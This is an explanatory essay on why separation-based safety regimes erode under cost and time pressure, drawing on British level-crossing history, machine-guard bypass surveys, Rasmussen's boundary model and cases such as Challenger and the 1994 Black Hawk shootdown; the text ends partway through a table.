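# Why safety separation regimes erode under productivity pressure

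## What does it mean to keep people and machines apart?

At a level crossing, a road runs straight across railway tracks. At a busy one in Victorian Britain, a keeper made sure that trains and road traffic never used it at the same time. When a train was due, the keeper swung the gates shut across the road, then went back to the signal levers and set the signals to clear. The keeper could not reverse the order, because a mechanical link held the signals at danger until the gates had closed. Trains needed this protection because they are heavy and their steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so an express at 85 miles an hour takes about 1,500 yards to stop.

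The arrangement was safe but slow. At Great Coates, near Grimsby, a signalman turned a wheel in the signal box to swing four gates, which closed alternately across the road and the railway, according to a Ministry of Transport accident report. The Ministry's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968) found that a passenger train closed the road for three or four minutes on average and a freight train for five or six, and that a second train coming the other way could double the wait. In *Level Crossing Protection*, a 1954 talk to fellow engineers, the signal engineer Jack Loosemore described drivers' "feeling of utter frustration" as they waited for a goods train to appear.

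The keeper, gates and signals formed a separation regime, which is a set of rules and devices that keeps people and a hazardous machine apart in space, in time, or by requiring permission before the machine acts. The opposite is mixing, where people and machines work or move in the same space at the same time. Since the 1950s, railways, factories and vehicle developers have all moved some way from separation towards mixing, usually to save time or money and usually arguing that a newer safeguard would serve the same purpose as the old one.

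### Space, time and authority

Separation in space puts distance or a solid object between the person and the machine. Examples include the fence around an electricity substation and a metal cover bolted over a drive belt. *Introduction to machinery safety*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells employers to enclose dangerous parts behind fixed guards wherever that is practical. HSE's *Safe interventions* also raises the option of guarding a whole section of a production line, called a cell, at a distance. The fences around early industrial robots worked this way.

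Separation in time lets a person and a machine use the same place, but never at once. A washing machine, for example, keeps its door locked while the drum turns. This lock is an interlock, a device that prevents one action until another condition is met. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a survey of how different industries use the idea, cites the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson's description of an interlock as something that enforces correct sequencing or isolates two events in time. The link between the crossing gates and the signals was also an interlock.

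Separation by authority means that a machine may not act until an authorised person allows it. For example, under the HSE guidance, only an authorised person should remove the danger tag from a broken machine, and only once satisfied that the machine is safe. Permit-to-work systems put the same rule in writing for maintenance crews. A permission prompt applies it to an AI agent (an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands, to complete a task) by asking a person to approve the agent's next step before it runs.

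These forms differ in how hard they are to ignore. Sklet reports a classification by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel that shows this. A wall physically stops an action. An interlock sets a condition the user must meet before continuing. A sign or signal only marks a limit, and people can disregard it. A rule that exists only in people's knowledge isn't present at the site in any form. A danger tag is therefore weaker than a padlock through the power switch, though both express the same decision.

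Most working regimes combine several forms of separation, and outsiders can easily misjudge which one is protecting them. The British public came to believe that an interlock protected every public crossing. The Ministry of Transport inquiry found that in 1966, 514 of about 2,500 public crossings had gates that were not linked to the signals. Those gates looked the same to a driver, but the keeper had to get the order of events right every time.

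### Why isolation ranks above vigilance

Safety engineers have a standard ranking of protective measures, the hierarchy of controls. The version in NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has five levels, with the most effective at the top:

1. Elimination removes the hazard altogether. At a crossing this means a bridge or a tunnel.
2. Substitution swaps the hazard for a safer alternative, such as plant-based ink for a solvent-based one.
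3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching people. Fences, guards and interlocks belong here.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter an area.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a hard hat, goes on the person.

The levels are ranked by how much effort they require from people. The upper three control exposure "without significant human interaction", in NIOSH's words, while the lower two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors, who get tired, distracted and busy. Separation by authority ranks low unless a lock or an interlock backs it up, because a rule about who may approve an action is an administrative control, on the same level as a training course.

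British law sets a similar order for factory work. Regulation 11 of *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* requires employers to use fixed guards as far as practicable. Where fixed guards are not practicable, employers must use other guards or protection devices. Where those are not practicable either, they must provide tools that keep hands clear, such as push-sticks, along with training and supervision.

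Reasonable evidence supports the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) pooled 100 studies covering 120 attempts to reduce workplace accidents. Engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches, and the effect was greatest where nobody at the workplace had to decide to use the control. Safety training did little on its own. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, the search stopped in July 2015, and the reviewers could not check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The review is therefore better evidence for the order of the levels than for how much they differ in effectiveness.

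Level crossings show the same pattern. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2011) found that automatic open crossings, which have train-activated warning lights but no barriers, were the highest-risk type of crossing for vehicle drivers on public roads.

The hierarchy does not account for cost, which is often the reason a hazard remains. The Ministry of Transport inquiry accepted that a bridge was the safest crossing, but estimated that one would cost at least £100,000 at a simple rural site. Britain then had 2,425 public level crossings, so bridging them all would have cost more than £240 million at the time. Brian Gibbens, the barrister who led the inquiry, thought the idea "rather ludicrous" for places like Hixon, the Staffordshire village where the accident had happened. He argued that £100,000 spent on saving one life at a crossing was misspent if it left nothing to fix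 a blind bend where ten people died every year. That is a fair argument for accepting less than the best protection in a particular place, but only if somebody does fix the bend.

### What takes separation's place

A replacement safeguard is a measure used instead of separation, such as a sensor, a speed limit or an automated check. Most of those in use do one of three things: detect people and slow or stop the machine, limit the harm contact can cause, or make the exposed person responsible for staying safe.

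Detection is most familiar in factories. A light beam across the front of a press, or a pressure-sensitive mat on the floor around it, can stop the machine when somebody comes too close. HSE allows such devices where other guards are not practical, so it ranks them below a bolted cover. Sklet's distinction between passive and active barriers helps to explain why. A passive barrier, such as a fence, protects without doing anything. An active barrier generally needs a sensor, a part that decides and a part that acts on the decision, and all three have to work fast enough every time. If each part works 99 times out of 100 and the parts fail independently, the whole chain works about 97 times out of 100, so it fails about three times as often as any one part.

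Limiting harm starts from the assumption that contact will sometimes happen, an idea with a long history in injury research. The American physician William Haddon treated injury as energy reaching a body that cannot absorb it, and drew up ten ways to interrupt the process. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists them. They include separating person and hazard in space or time and putting a barrier between them, but also reducing the amount of the hazard and modifying its basic qualities. Speed is the obvious thing to reduce, because a moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. This can make a light robot arm fairly harmless, but an express train is so heavy that halving its speed does very little to protect a person in front of it.

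Making the exposed person responsible is the cheapest of the three and the easiest to overlook, since it often comes with new equipment. In 1957 British officials proposed replacing some manned gates with automatic half-barriers, which an approaching train lowers across half of the road. They wrote that the public would have to accept "the responsibility of the individual to protect himself" from the railway. An automatic half-barrier is a detection system in the sense that it detects the train, but nothing in the original design could detect a car stuck on the rails or warn the train driver of one. The Ministry of Transport inquiry concluded that the entire responsibility for preventing a collision had passed to the road user. In terms of the hierarchy, a warning that relied on people to heed it had replaced an engineering control.

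### Telling erosion from replacement

Erosion means losing separation without replacing it with a safeguard shown to protect people just as well. It can be informal, when people ignore the rules, or formal, when an authority relaxes them. In one case described by HSE, a company modified a machine for inspecting rubber and cloth, removing the guards where the rollers meet and adding an unguarded roller. It did not check whether the machine was still safe to use. The rollers crushed a worker to death, and the company faced prosecution.

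Letting people and machines mix sometimes leaves people as safe as they were, or safer. Separation can also fail because gatekeepers make mistakes. In 1956 Britain's chief railway inspector wrote that reliable gatekeepers were getting harder to find, and cited recent accidents as evidence. HSE warns that workers may override a safeguard that is inconvenient to use, so a light beam that stays switched on can protect better than a gate wedged open. The 1998 regulations require that a guard not create extra risk or unduly block the operator's view of the machine where the operator needs to see it.

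To tell whether separation has eroded or been justifiably replaced, it helps to ask who decided on the change, what took separation's place, and whether anyone measured the new risk both per use and in total.

It matters who decides, because savings and risks often fall on different people. The Ministry of Transport inquiry estimated that each conversion to automatic barriers saved British Railways between £900 and £3,500 a year. Road users had shorter waits, but they and the people on the trains also bore any new danger. Parliament had at least debated the change and passed an Act permitting it, whereas a shift supervisor who removes a guard to meet a deadline leaves no such record. As a rough first guide, a replacement that sits lower on the hierarchy than separation needs better evidence.

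Comparisons most often go wrong in how risk is measured. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway, gives each of its crossings two scores. As Network Rail's *Active level crossings* explains, a letter from A (worst) to M gives the risk to one person crossing once, and a number from 1 (worst) to 13 gives the combined risk to everybody, including people on the trains. The scores can rank two crossings in opposite orders, so somebody who wanted to call either one safer could cite a score to support it. In one assessment, Network Rail (2018) gave a crossing near Newhaven, on the Sussex coast, a C and a 9. At Arbroath in Scotland, where a public road crosses two tracks, Network Rail (2018) gave an F and a 4. Arbroath was safer for each person crossing, but its expected toll of deaths and weighted injuries was about 140 times as high.

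Totals can also hide a change over time. Network Rail's *Enhancing Level Crossing Safety 2019-2029* (2020) reports that the number of incidents had held steady while the number of crossings fell considerably, so there were more incidents per crossing than five years earlier. A rate per crossing can also mislead when some crossings are busier than others. The Ministry of Transport inquiry quoted Dutch figures for 1964 to 1966 of 6.1 train collisions per 100 automatic crossings, against fewer than 2 per 100 manned ones. Gibbens attributed the difference to the manned crossings' much lower "traffic moment", the number of trains per day multiplied by the number of road vehicles per day.

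The weakness of British data from the same period was instead that there was hardly any. Between 1964 and 1967, 31 people died at manned crossings, or about 0.3 a year per 100 crossings. The rate at automatic half-barriers was slightly lower, but it was based on a single death. Gibbens thought it was probably too early for a valid comparison. In April 1968, one collision at an automatic crossing at Beckingham killed five people.

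## Why does pressure to produce wear safeguards down?

British officials could learn very little from a single death at automatic half-barriers about how dangerous the barriers were. Anyone who works beside a dangerous machine has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The minutes that a shortcut saves are obvious immediately, while the injury it may cause could be decades away. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gave the best-known account of where this leads. Rasmussen, who had started out designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants, came to believe that accident investigators spent too much effort on finding the person who had broken a rule and too little on the conditions that made breaking it sensible.

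### The boundary model

Rasmussen's boundary model treats a way of working as a point that can move within a space with three edges. Past the first edge, the work costs more than it brings in and the business fails. Past the second, the workload is more than people can or will bear. Past the third, the limit of safe performance, people can lose control of the process and, if they can't recover, have an accident. There is usually plenty of room between the edges because no set of instructions specifies every detail of a job.

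A packing line might sit behind a gate with an interlock that cuts the power when the gate opens. Boxes jam several times a shift, and the official way to clear a jam is to open the gate, wait for the line to stop, free the box, close the gate and restart the line. On a busy day, somebody frees the box by reaching round the side of the gate instead. Rasmussen compared such small variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. They happen all the time as conditions change, and people discover easier ways of working through them.

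Two pressures act on this random movement. Managers want lower costs, which pushes the work away from the first edge, and workers want less effort, which pushes it away from the second. Reaching round the gate reduces both cost and effort, so the habit is likely to stick. As such shortcuts accumulate, the work moves towards the third edge, although nobody has asked for more risk.

Safety campaigns counter this pressure only while someone keeps them going. Extra safety margin can also protect less than expected, because people tend to use it up, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Rasmussen thought it more promising to show people where the limit lay and let them practise working near it. *Going Solid*, an article that applies his model to hospitals, stresses that the model describes where work tends to go, not where it ought to go.

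Showing people the limit is difficult because the third edge is much harder to see than the other two. A firm can read its distance from bankruptcy in its accounts, and exhausted workers know that they are exhausted. In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, Marais (2005) attributes the difference to time. Organisations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term.

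Backup safeguards make the edge of safe operation even harder to see. Suppose the packing line also has a sensor that stops it when a hand comes near, and that the interlock and the sensor each fail, independently, once in every 1,000 times somebody reaches in. Both fail together about once in a million reaches. If someone defeats the interlock, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. With one reach per working day, the average wait for an injury drops from about 4,500 years to about four and a half. The crew could still easily go two years without an injury, while the line runs faster. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, layered defences are likely to decay systematically, because breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect. Uber removed such a layer when it took the second operator out of its test cars.

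Other people's decisions can also move the edge. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident back through decisions in separate parts of the business. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had all affected the ship's stability. Managers had moved the ship to a port with a different type of berth, which changed the docking procedure, and they were pressing crews to work faster. Each decision made some sense locally, but none of the people making them could see how much of their safety margins the others had already lost.

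He went further and argued that if one of these causes had been absent, another would probably have triggered the accident later. That is much harder to support, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the ferry if its doors had been shut. A safeguard that blocks the final step may permanently prevent the accident, even if the rest of the organisation has drifted badly. An indicator light on the bridge showing the position of the doors is an obvious candidate.

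Researchers later turned the boundary model into a system dynamics simulation, a computer model in which quantities feed back on one another over time. In a variety of scenarios, the simulation reproduced the pattern Rasmussen had described, in which pressure for better performance moved the organisation towards the limit, where it operated at a very high risk of catastrophic failure. The simulation is a useful check that the theory is consistent, since contradictions are easy to miss in a verbal argument about several interacting pressures. It isn't evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built the pressures in.

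### What a worker learns and what a firm learns

Simple arithmetic shows why workers learn so little from experience about the risk of a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut has a 1 in 50,000 chance of injuring the person who takes it, and each worker takes it once a shift, 220 shifts a year.

| Who is watching | Shortcuts per year | Average wait for one injury |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 220 | 227 years |
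| A supervisor with a crew of 10 | 2,200 | 23 years |
| A firm with 1,000 such workers | 220,000 | 12 weeks |

The firm should expect about 4.4 injuries a year. Over a 40-year career, a worker would take the shortcut 8,800 times and still have about an 84% chance of retiring unhurt. Most workers could therefore truthfully say that they had taken it for their whole career and it had never hurt them. Many supervisors could say the same of their crews.

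A clean record rules out less than people tend to think. If a shortcut has a risk *p* of causing injury each time it is used, the chance of no injury in *n* uses is roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* reaches 3. After *n* uses without an injury, one can therefore be 95% confident only that the risk per use is below about 3 in *n*. Ten clean years at 220 uses a year come to 2,200 uses, which rules out risks worse than about 1 in 730. From that record, a worker couldn't tell whether the shortcut's risk was 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 1,000.

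The shortcut's benefit comes on every shift. If it saves two minutes, each worker gains a little over seven hours a year and the firm gains about 7,300, roughly the working hours of four full-time employees. The firm is then accepting 4.4 injuries a year in exchange for the labour of four people, and few managers would knowingly agree to that. But nobody has to make that decision as a whole, because workers decide each time a box jams, with good reason to expect that nothing will happen. A person who approves one harmless request after another from an AI agent gets much the same feedback.

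The firm at least has enough injuries to learn from, but it can connect them only if accident reports mention the shortcut, which workers have an obvious reason to leave out. Chance also makes an improvement harder to see. If half the workforce gave up the shortcut, the expected number of injuries would fall to 2.2 a year, but about one year in every five or six would still have four or more. A manager who had paid for the improvement could look at such a year and conclude that it hadn't worked.

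### When the exception becomes the standard

The safety standard itself can also move, a process the American sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the case of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the original design did not allow for hot gas eroding them. From 1981 onwards, engineers found eroded rings on boosters recovered from successful flights. They analysed the damage, explained it and judged that enough margin remained. They could then compare the next damaged ring with damage they had already accepted, instead of with the original design.

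In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and the formal reviews recorded each new level of damage as an acceptable risk. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Schedule and budget pressure mattered because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal. This is a different mechanism from a worker reaching round a gate, and in some ways a more worrying one, because an auditor who checked for broken rules would have found the paperwork largely in order.

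Marais reviewed normalization of deviance alongside two other theories and judged that all three offered useful insights but had significant limitations as a basis for assessing and managing risk. One limitation is that normalization of deviance explains how people get used to warnings, but not which of the anomalies they accept will eventually kill someone. Engineers accept anomalies all the time, and most turn out to be harmless.

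Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational scholar, used the term "practical drift" for what happens when several groups adapt separately. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises him as saying that local units adapt the rules to their own surroundings and gradually move away from the central design. Each unit's version works well because on most days the units hardly depend on one another. Problems arise on the rare day when they do, and each unit assumes that the others are still following the original rules.

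Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) developed the idea from an accident over northern Iraq, in which the safeguard that failed was a form of separation in time. From 1991, a US-led coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area north of the 36th parallel. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative arm of the US Congress, fighters were supposed to search the zone with radar at the start of each mission before any other aircraft entered. The rule protected the slower aircraft from Iraqi fighters. It also protected them from their own side, because they would not yet be in the zone when the first fighters searched it, and anything those fighters found would probably be hostile.

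The rule suited the Air Force, whose aircraft flew in large scheduled groups, but not the Army's Black Hawk helicopters, which carried supplies and officials to a base just inside Iraq and on to Kurdish villages at times that were hard to predict. The daily flight order listed flying times for the other aircraft, but for the helicopters it listed only "as required". According to Snook, it had become routine for the helicopters to enter the zone before the fighters. The Army and the Air Force had each settled into a different workable version of the rules.

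On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawk helicopters were already deep in the zone when two F-15 fighters arrived to search it. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft controlling the traffic, knew the helicopters were there, but nobody told the fighter pilots, even after they twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS. The helicopter crews could not hear these reports because they were on a different radio frequency. Each fighter made one pass to identify the helicopters by eye, but probably flew too fast and too far away to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, and the fighters shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard.

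Other safeguards had also weakened. An officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop an attack, and fighter pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to that officer. GAO reports that, in the opinion of Air Force investigators, standards had slipped so far that this "may not have been common practice". About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the officer on the AWACS to break off an interception. The director of operations responded by telling the F-15 representative that the officer's word was final. In the hierarchy of controls, that rule was an administrative control, and the reminder about it failed within two weeks.

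The operation's record until then had looked excellent. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, pointed out that crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident. By the same arithmetic as before, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates worse than about one in 17,000 flying hours. At 50 hours a day, it was therefore consistent with roughly one major accident a year, a rate no commander would have accepted.

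The case is stronger evidence for practical drift than for Rasmussen's cost pressure. The rule eroded because it was awkward to apply to helicopters with irregular schedules, not because anyone was trying to save money. The shootdown also had many other causes. One official counted more than 130 separate mistakes, and officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had discipline problems, an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots and no reason to hurry. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, treat the shootdown as a case of inadequate control at every level of the organisation.

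Still, the corrections suggest that the separation would have been easy to repair. Beginning the next day, commanders listed the helicopters' flight times in the daily order and gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters. They also had white stripes painted on the rotor blades.

### Testing the theory on machine guards

Disasters are a poor test of the boundary model because it is loose enough to fit almost any accident in retrospect. Its predictions about ordinary workplaces are a more useful test. If the model is right, people should defeat safeguards (disable or bypass them so that the machine can run without them) most often where the safeguards add the most time and effort to the work, and more often where managers tolerate it. They should also do this on modern machines as well as worn-out ones.

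According to DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation, researchers consulted about 1,000 experts for a report published in 2006. The experts estimated that people had defeated safeguards, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The researchers also recorded more than 200 recent cases in detail. The great majority of the machines involved were recently built and carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements. In some cases the supplier had explained how to bypass the safeguard and provided the tools.

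DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that people defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines. This included 17.2% where they did so temporarily, for a particular task, and 10% where they left the safeguard defeated. The overall estimate was 39.6% in wood and metal processing and 22.4% in the chemical industry.

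The survey also asked how often people defeated each type of safeguard. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

| Type of safeguard | Frequently | Permanently | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as a gate with an interlock | 39.1% | 6.3% | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as a fence or a machine cover | 27.7% | 4.4% | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light beams and pressure mats | 13.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |

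We would expect this pattern if effort matters. A movable guard is there because people need regular access, so it gets in their way many times a day. A light beam hardly gets in the way, and DGUV gives this as the reason people leave such devices alone.

The finding complicates the ranking of safeguards, in which a solid guard comes above a sensor. Suppose a guard prevents 99.9% of injuries when in place, but workers bypass it for a fifth of their exposure to the hazard. Overall, it prevents about 80% of injuries. A sensor that works 97% of the time, but that workers bypass for only a twentieth of their exposure, prevents about 92%. These numbers are invented, and the survey can't supply real ones because it counted opinions about frequency, not hours of exposure.

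Respondents also said that people most often defeated safeguards when finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up and adjusting machines (52.1%) and repairing them (51.1%). In all of these jobs, the worker needs to see the machine moving, often from close up. If the manufacturer has not provided a safe way to do this, the worker must either defeat the guard or leave the job undone.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* supports this on a small scale. It lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard and tests the list in four companies. Some incentives concern speed, such as a guard that slows production, and others concern management, such as a manager who orders or ignores the bypass. At one company, safety staff assessed eight activities, including adjusting a valve and checking a belt. All eight shared an incentive, because the machine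 had no special mode for the work and nobody could do it without removing the guard. The designers had provided a guard for normal production but had not allowed for these other tasks, so carelessness seems a poor explanation for removing it.

### What managers know

In the boundary model, managers supply half of the pressure, so it matters whether they know that workers are defeating safeguards. In the second German survey, 50.7% of respondents said that someone in their company had defeated a safeguard with a superior's knowledge. Only 16.9% could clearly say that this had not happened.

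DGUV then compared companies where superiors tolerated the practice, at least in some circumstances, with companies where they did not. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a defeated safeguard in the first group and 22.9% in the second. For permanently defeated safeguards, the estimates were 10.9% and 5.7%. The accident rates were 36.8% and 17.9%. These rates look like the proportions of respondents who knew of any accident from a defeated safeguard in their company, rather than rates per worker or per year.

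Tolerance may well cause some of this gap, but the survey can't show how much. Investigating an accident can reveal that the supervisor already knew about the defeated safeguard, which would make companies with accidents look more tolerant than companies where nobody had investigated. Company size is a less likely explanation. Managers in firms with fewer than 50 employees were more likely to know of defeated safeguards than managers in large firms (59.1% against 45%), but small firms also have fewer machines and fewer workers who could have an accident, which should have narrowed the gap, if anything. Even where managers did not tolerate defeating safeguards, respondents thought it affected more than a fifth of machines, so strict supervisors had not removed the incentive.

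All of these figures are expert estimates, not counts of bypassed guards in a representative sample of factories. The second survey recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. More than half of the respondents worked in or for companies with at least 250 employees, where defeating was less common. These biases could easily have opposite effects on the estimates. At least one figure in the report also can't be right as printed. According to the report, all of the respondents who would accept defeating, 18.6% of the total, came from firms with fewer than 50 employees, but only 14% of respondents came from such firms.

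The two surveys' figures, 37% and 27.2%, are not directly comparable because it is unclear which machines the 2006 study covered. Its official summary describes stationary industrial machines in general, while the later report says it covered safeguards on metalworking machines. If the later report is correct, the best comparison is the second survey's figure for wood and metal processing, which was 39.6%. However, 57.3% of respondents believed that the practice had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% believed it had become more common. A decline in the practice would not refute the boundary model, which allows for pressure in the other direction, and Germany had tightened its rules since 2006. But it would count against any version of the model in which safeguards always weaken over time.

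### Money and injuries

A better test would measure pressure and injuries separately, so that nobody's opinion of a company could influence both. Financial economists Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel came closest to this in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), which combined US government injury records with stock analysts' profit forecasts. A manager whose company is about to fall just short of a forecast has a strong reason to raise profit slightly. Injury rates were significantly higher in companies that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts than in companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

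Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that only just met or beat them, so being busy when business is good does not seem to explain the extra injuries. Caskey and Ozel linked those injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which are close to the two pressures in Rasmussen's model. The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions had a larger presence and where insurance premiums were more sensitive to injury claims. This suggests that the pressure does less damage when somebody can push back or when the company pays for the injuries.

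In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates rose with a company's borrowing and when its cash flow fell, and declined when cash flow unexpectedly improved. Changes in cash flow that come from outside the workplace make it less likely that bad management caused both the financial trouble and the injuries.

Both studies are about injuries in general, and neither followed a particular guard from installation until someone wedged it open. They support the first link in the argument, from financial pressure to harm, and the German surveys support the idea that people defeat the safeguards that require the most effort. No study here shows that financial pressure led people to defeat guards and that those defeated guards then led to the injuries.

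### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

After an accident, investigators nearly always find that rules were ignored, but they could probably find the same at a company that had never had one. Rasmussen accepted this. He thought people practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice. The *Challenger*, *Herald of Free Enterprise* and Black Hawk cases became famous because they ended in disaster. They can show how drift might work, but not how common it is or how often an organisation drifts for years without harm.

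The objection has less force against the other evidence. The German researchers asked about defeated safeguards whether or not anyone had been hurt. In Caskey and Ozel's study, the analysts made their forecasts without knowing who would later be injured. Vaughan relied heavily on documents that engineers wrote before the launch, which recorded the standard as it changed.

The boundary model still has a real weakness. If nobody can say where the limit is until somebody crosses it, any organisation without an accident can be counted as not having crossed it yet, and no observation could prove the model wrong. The remedy is to decide in advance what to measure. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a way to do this for software systems and explains why it is difficult. Many useful signals, such as how a team divides its effort, are shares of a whole, so one share can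 rise only if another falls. Standard anomaly detection can confuse a harmless trade-off between shares with a build-up of risk. Software also changes so quickly that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare accident it was meant to predict. The paper sets out a vision, so it is not yet known whether the method gives useful warnings.

Physical separation is relatively easy to monitor because a gate is either open or shut. A factory can count how many guards are out of place at noon on a given day, and how many "temporary" bypasses are more than a week old. In northern Iraq, somebody could have counted the mornings on which helicopters entered the zone before the fighters did. These counts would not have shown exactly where the safety limit was, but they would have shown whether work was moving toward it.

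### When breaking the rule is the safer choice

A more basic objection is that work often stays safe because people depart from written rules. Rasmussen makes much of this case. The person who writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the person following it may have several under way, in conditions the writer did not foresee. Even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are unusually strict, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, and the changes looked rational given the workload and the time available. Civil servants can bring an office to a halt without going on strike by following every rule.

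This is a good argument against treating every departure as a step towards disaster and punishing workers for each one, but a weaker argument for removing a barrier. A worker who changes the order of steps in a procedure is still there to notice if it goes wrong, and can go back to the usual order next time, whereas a gate wedged open stays open after the worker goes home. DGUV regards permanently defeated safeguards as a particularly high risk because they endanger people who don't know that the protection has gone. Similarly, the helicopter crews over Iraq had a sensible reason to depart from the timetable, but the fighter pilots searching the zone were still relying on it.

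So it matters a great deal whether the people who depend on a safeguard know about the exception. Most respondents to the second German survey (81.4%) thought that defeating a safeguard should never be tolerated. Some of the others would allow it after a risk assessment and with other protective measures in place, when it is no longer really a shortcut. Machine builders can also design the exception into the machine, as a special mode for clearing faults or making adjustments. The guard can be open in this mode, but the machine moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. The study that tested the list of incentives gives a quarter of full speed as an example. At that speed, a moving part carries a sixteenth of the energy, and the worker can watch it from close up without wedging anything open.

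## How did manned gates at railway crossings give way to automatic barriers?

Parliament had ordered manned gates at Britain's railway crossings, and officials asked it for permission to remove them rather than breaking the rule. They wrote down their reasons, and much of that record is in the report of the Ministry of Transport inquiry into the Hixon accident. The inquiry heard 63 witnesses over 41 days, and its report quotes the earlier letters and reports at length.

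### A safe rule and its price

The Railway Clauses Consolidation Act 1845 required every public level crossing to have gates and someone to operate them. The gates normally stood closed across the road, which kept the railway fenced in. As road traffic grew, the government let busy crossings keep their gates open to the road instead, mostly where an interlock linked them to the signals. This was an early relaxation of the rule, but the interlock was a strong replacement safeguard.

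The rules then changed little until the 1950s, by which time they had become expensive to follow. Each train closed the road for three to six minutes, and far more vehicles were now waiting. The extra traffic also made more work for the keepers, so the busiest crossings needed three shifts a day, at a cost of up to £3,500 a year. The railways also said they were struggling to find reliable people for a tedious job. J. F. H. Tyler, British Railways' chief signal engineer, told the inquiry that this shortage had disappeared after the line closures of the 1960s, although the inquiry had heard the opposite for most of its hearings.

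In September 1956 Colonel G. R. S. Wilson, the Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways, explained the case for change in a letter to his colleague Colonel Denis McMullen. McMullen was about to lead a working party to France, Holland and Belgium. Wilson thought the gates had an excellent record, and wrote that "if it were only a question of safety", officials would be content to leave things alone. His reasons for change were the shortage of good gatekeepers and the cost, particularly at rural crossings where a keeper had little to do.

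### The 1957 report and Act

The working party found about 700 automatic half-barriers in France and 39 in Holland. Its report, published in March 1957, argued that the purpose of a crossing gate had changed. A heavy wooden gate could stop a horse and cart, but a car or lorry could smash through it, so by the 1950s the gate worked mainly as a large, conspicuous sign. A light barrier with reflectors could be just as conspicuous and move faster.

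This is a good argument about the gate but not about the interlock. The interlock protected people by holding back the train, whether or not a lorry could have broken through the gate. An automatic half-barrier would not hold back the train.

The report said that pedestrians and children, as well as drivers, should protect themselves. It called the belief that they needed full protection from trains "nowadays illogical", because many crossings already had side gates that anyone could open, and ordinary roads were at least as dangerous.

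The foreign evidence was less reassuring than the report's conclusion. The French had told the working party that eight accidents at their automatic half-barriers had killed 11 people in road vehicles and seven train passengers. France had introduced the barriers only in 1955. Even if all 700 had been working for two full years, the deaths would come to about 1.3 a year per 100 crossings, compared with about 0.3 at British manned crossings in the mid-1960s. The comparison is rough because French roads and railways differed from British ones, but it gives little reason to think Britain could remove its gates without making crossings less safe. McMullen nevertheless told a House of Commons committee that the new crossings would be no less safe than protected gates.

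Parliament agreed to the change in the British Transport Commission Act 1957. Under section 66, the Minister of Transport could exempt a crossing from the 1845 rules and set other conditions for it. Local councils had two months to object. The Act set no limits on road traffic or train speed at these crossings. Officials put those limits in a separate document, the Requirements, which they could revise without going back to Parliament.

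### How the limits loosened

The first Requirements were cautious, and British Railways had only two automatic crossings in use by the end of 1961. Officials then revised the limits three times in just over four years.

| Requirements | Road traffic allowed | Trains allowed | Automatic crossings in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Up to 1,000 motor vehicles a day | Up to 60 mph | 2 at the end of 1961 |
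| April 1962 | Up to 150 vehicles an hour in one direction at peak times | Preferably up to 60 mph, with about 70 mph possible; no more than two tracks | 6 at the end of 1963 |
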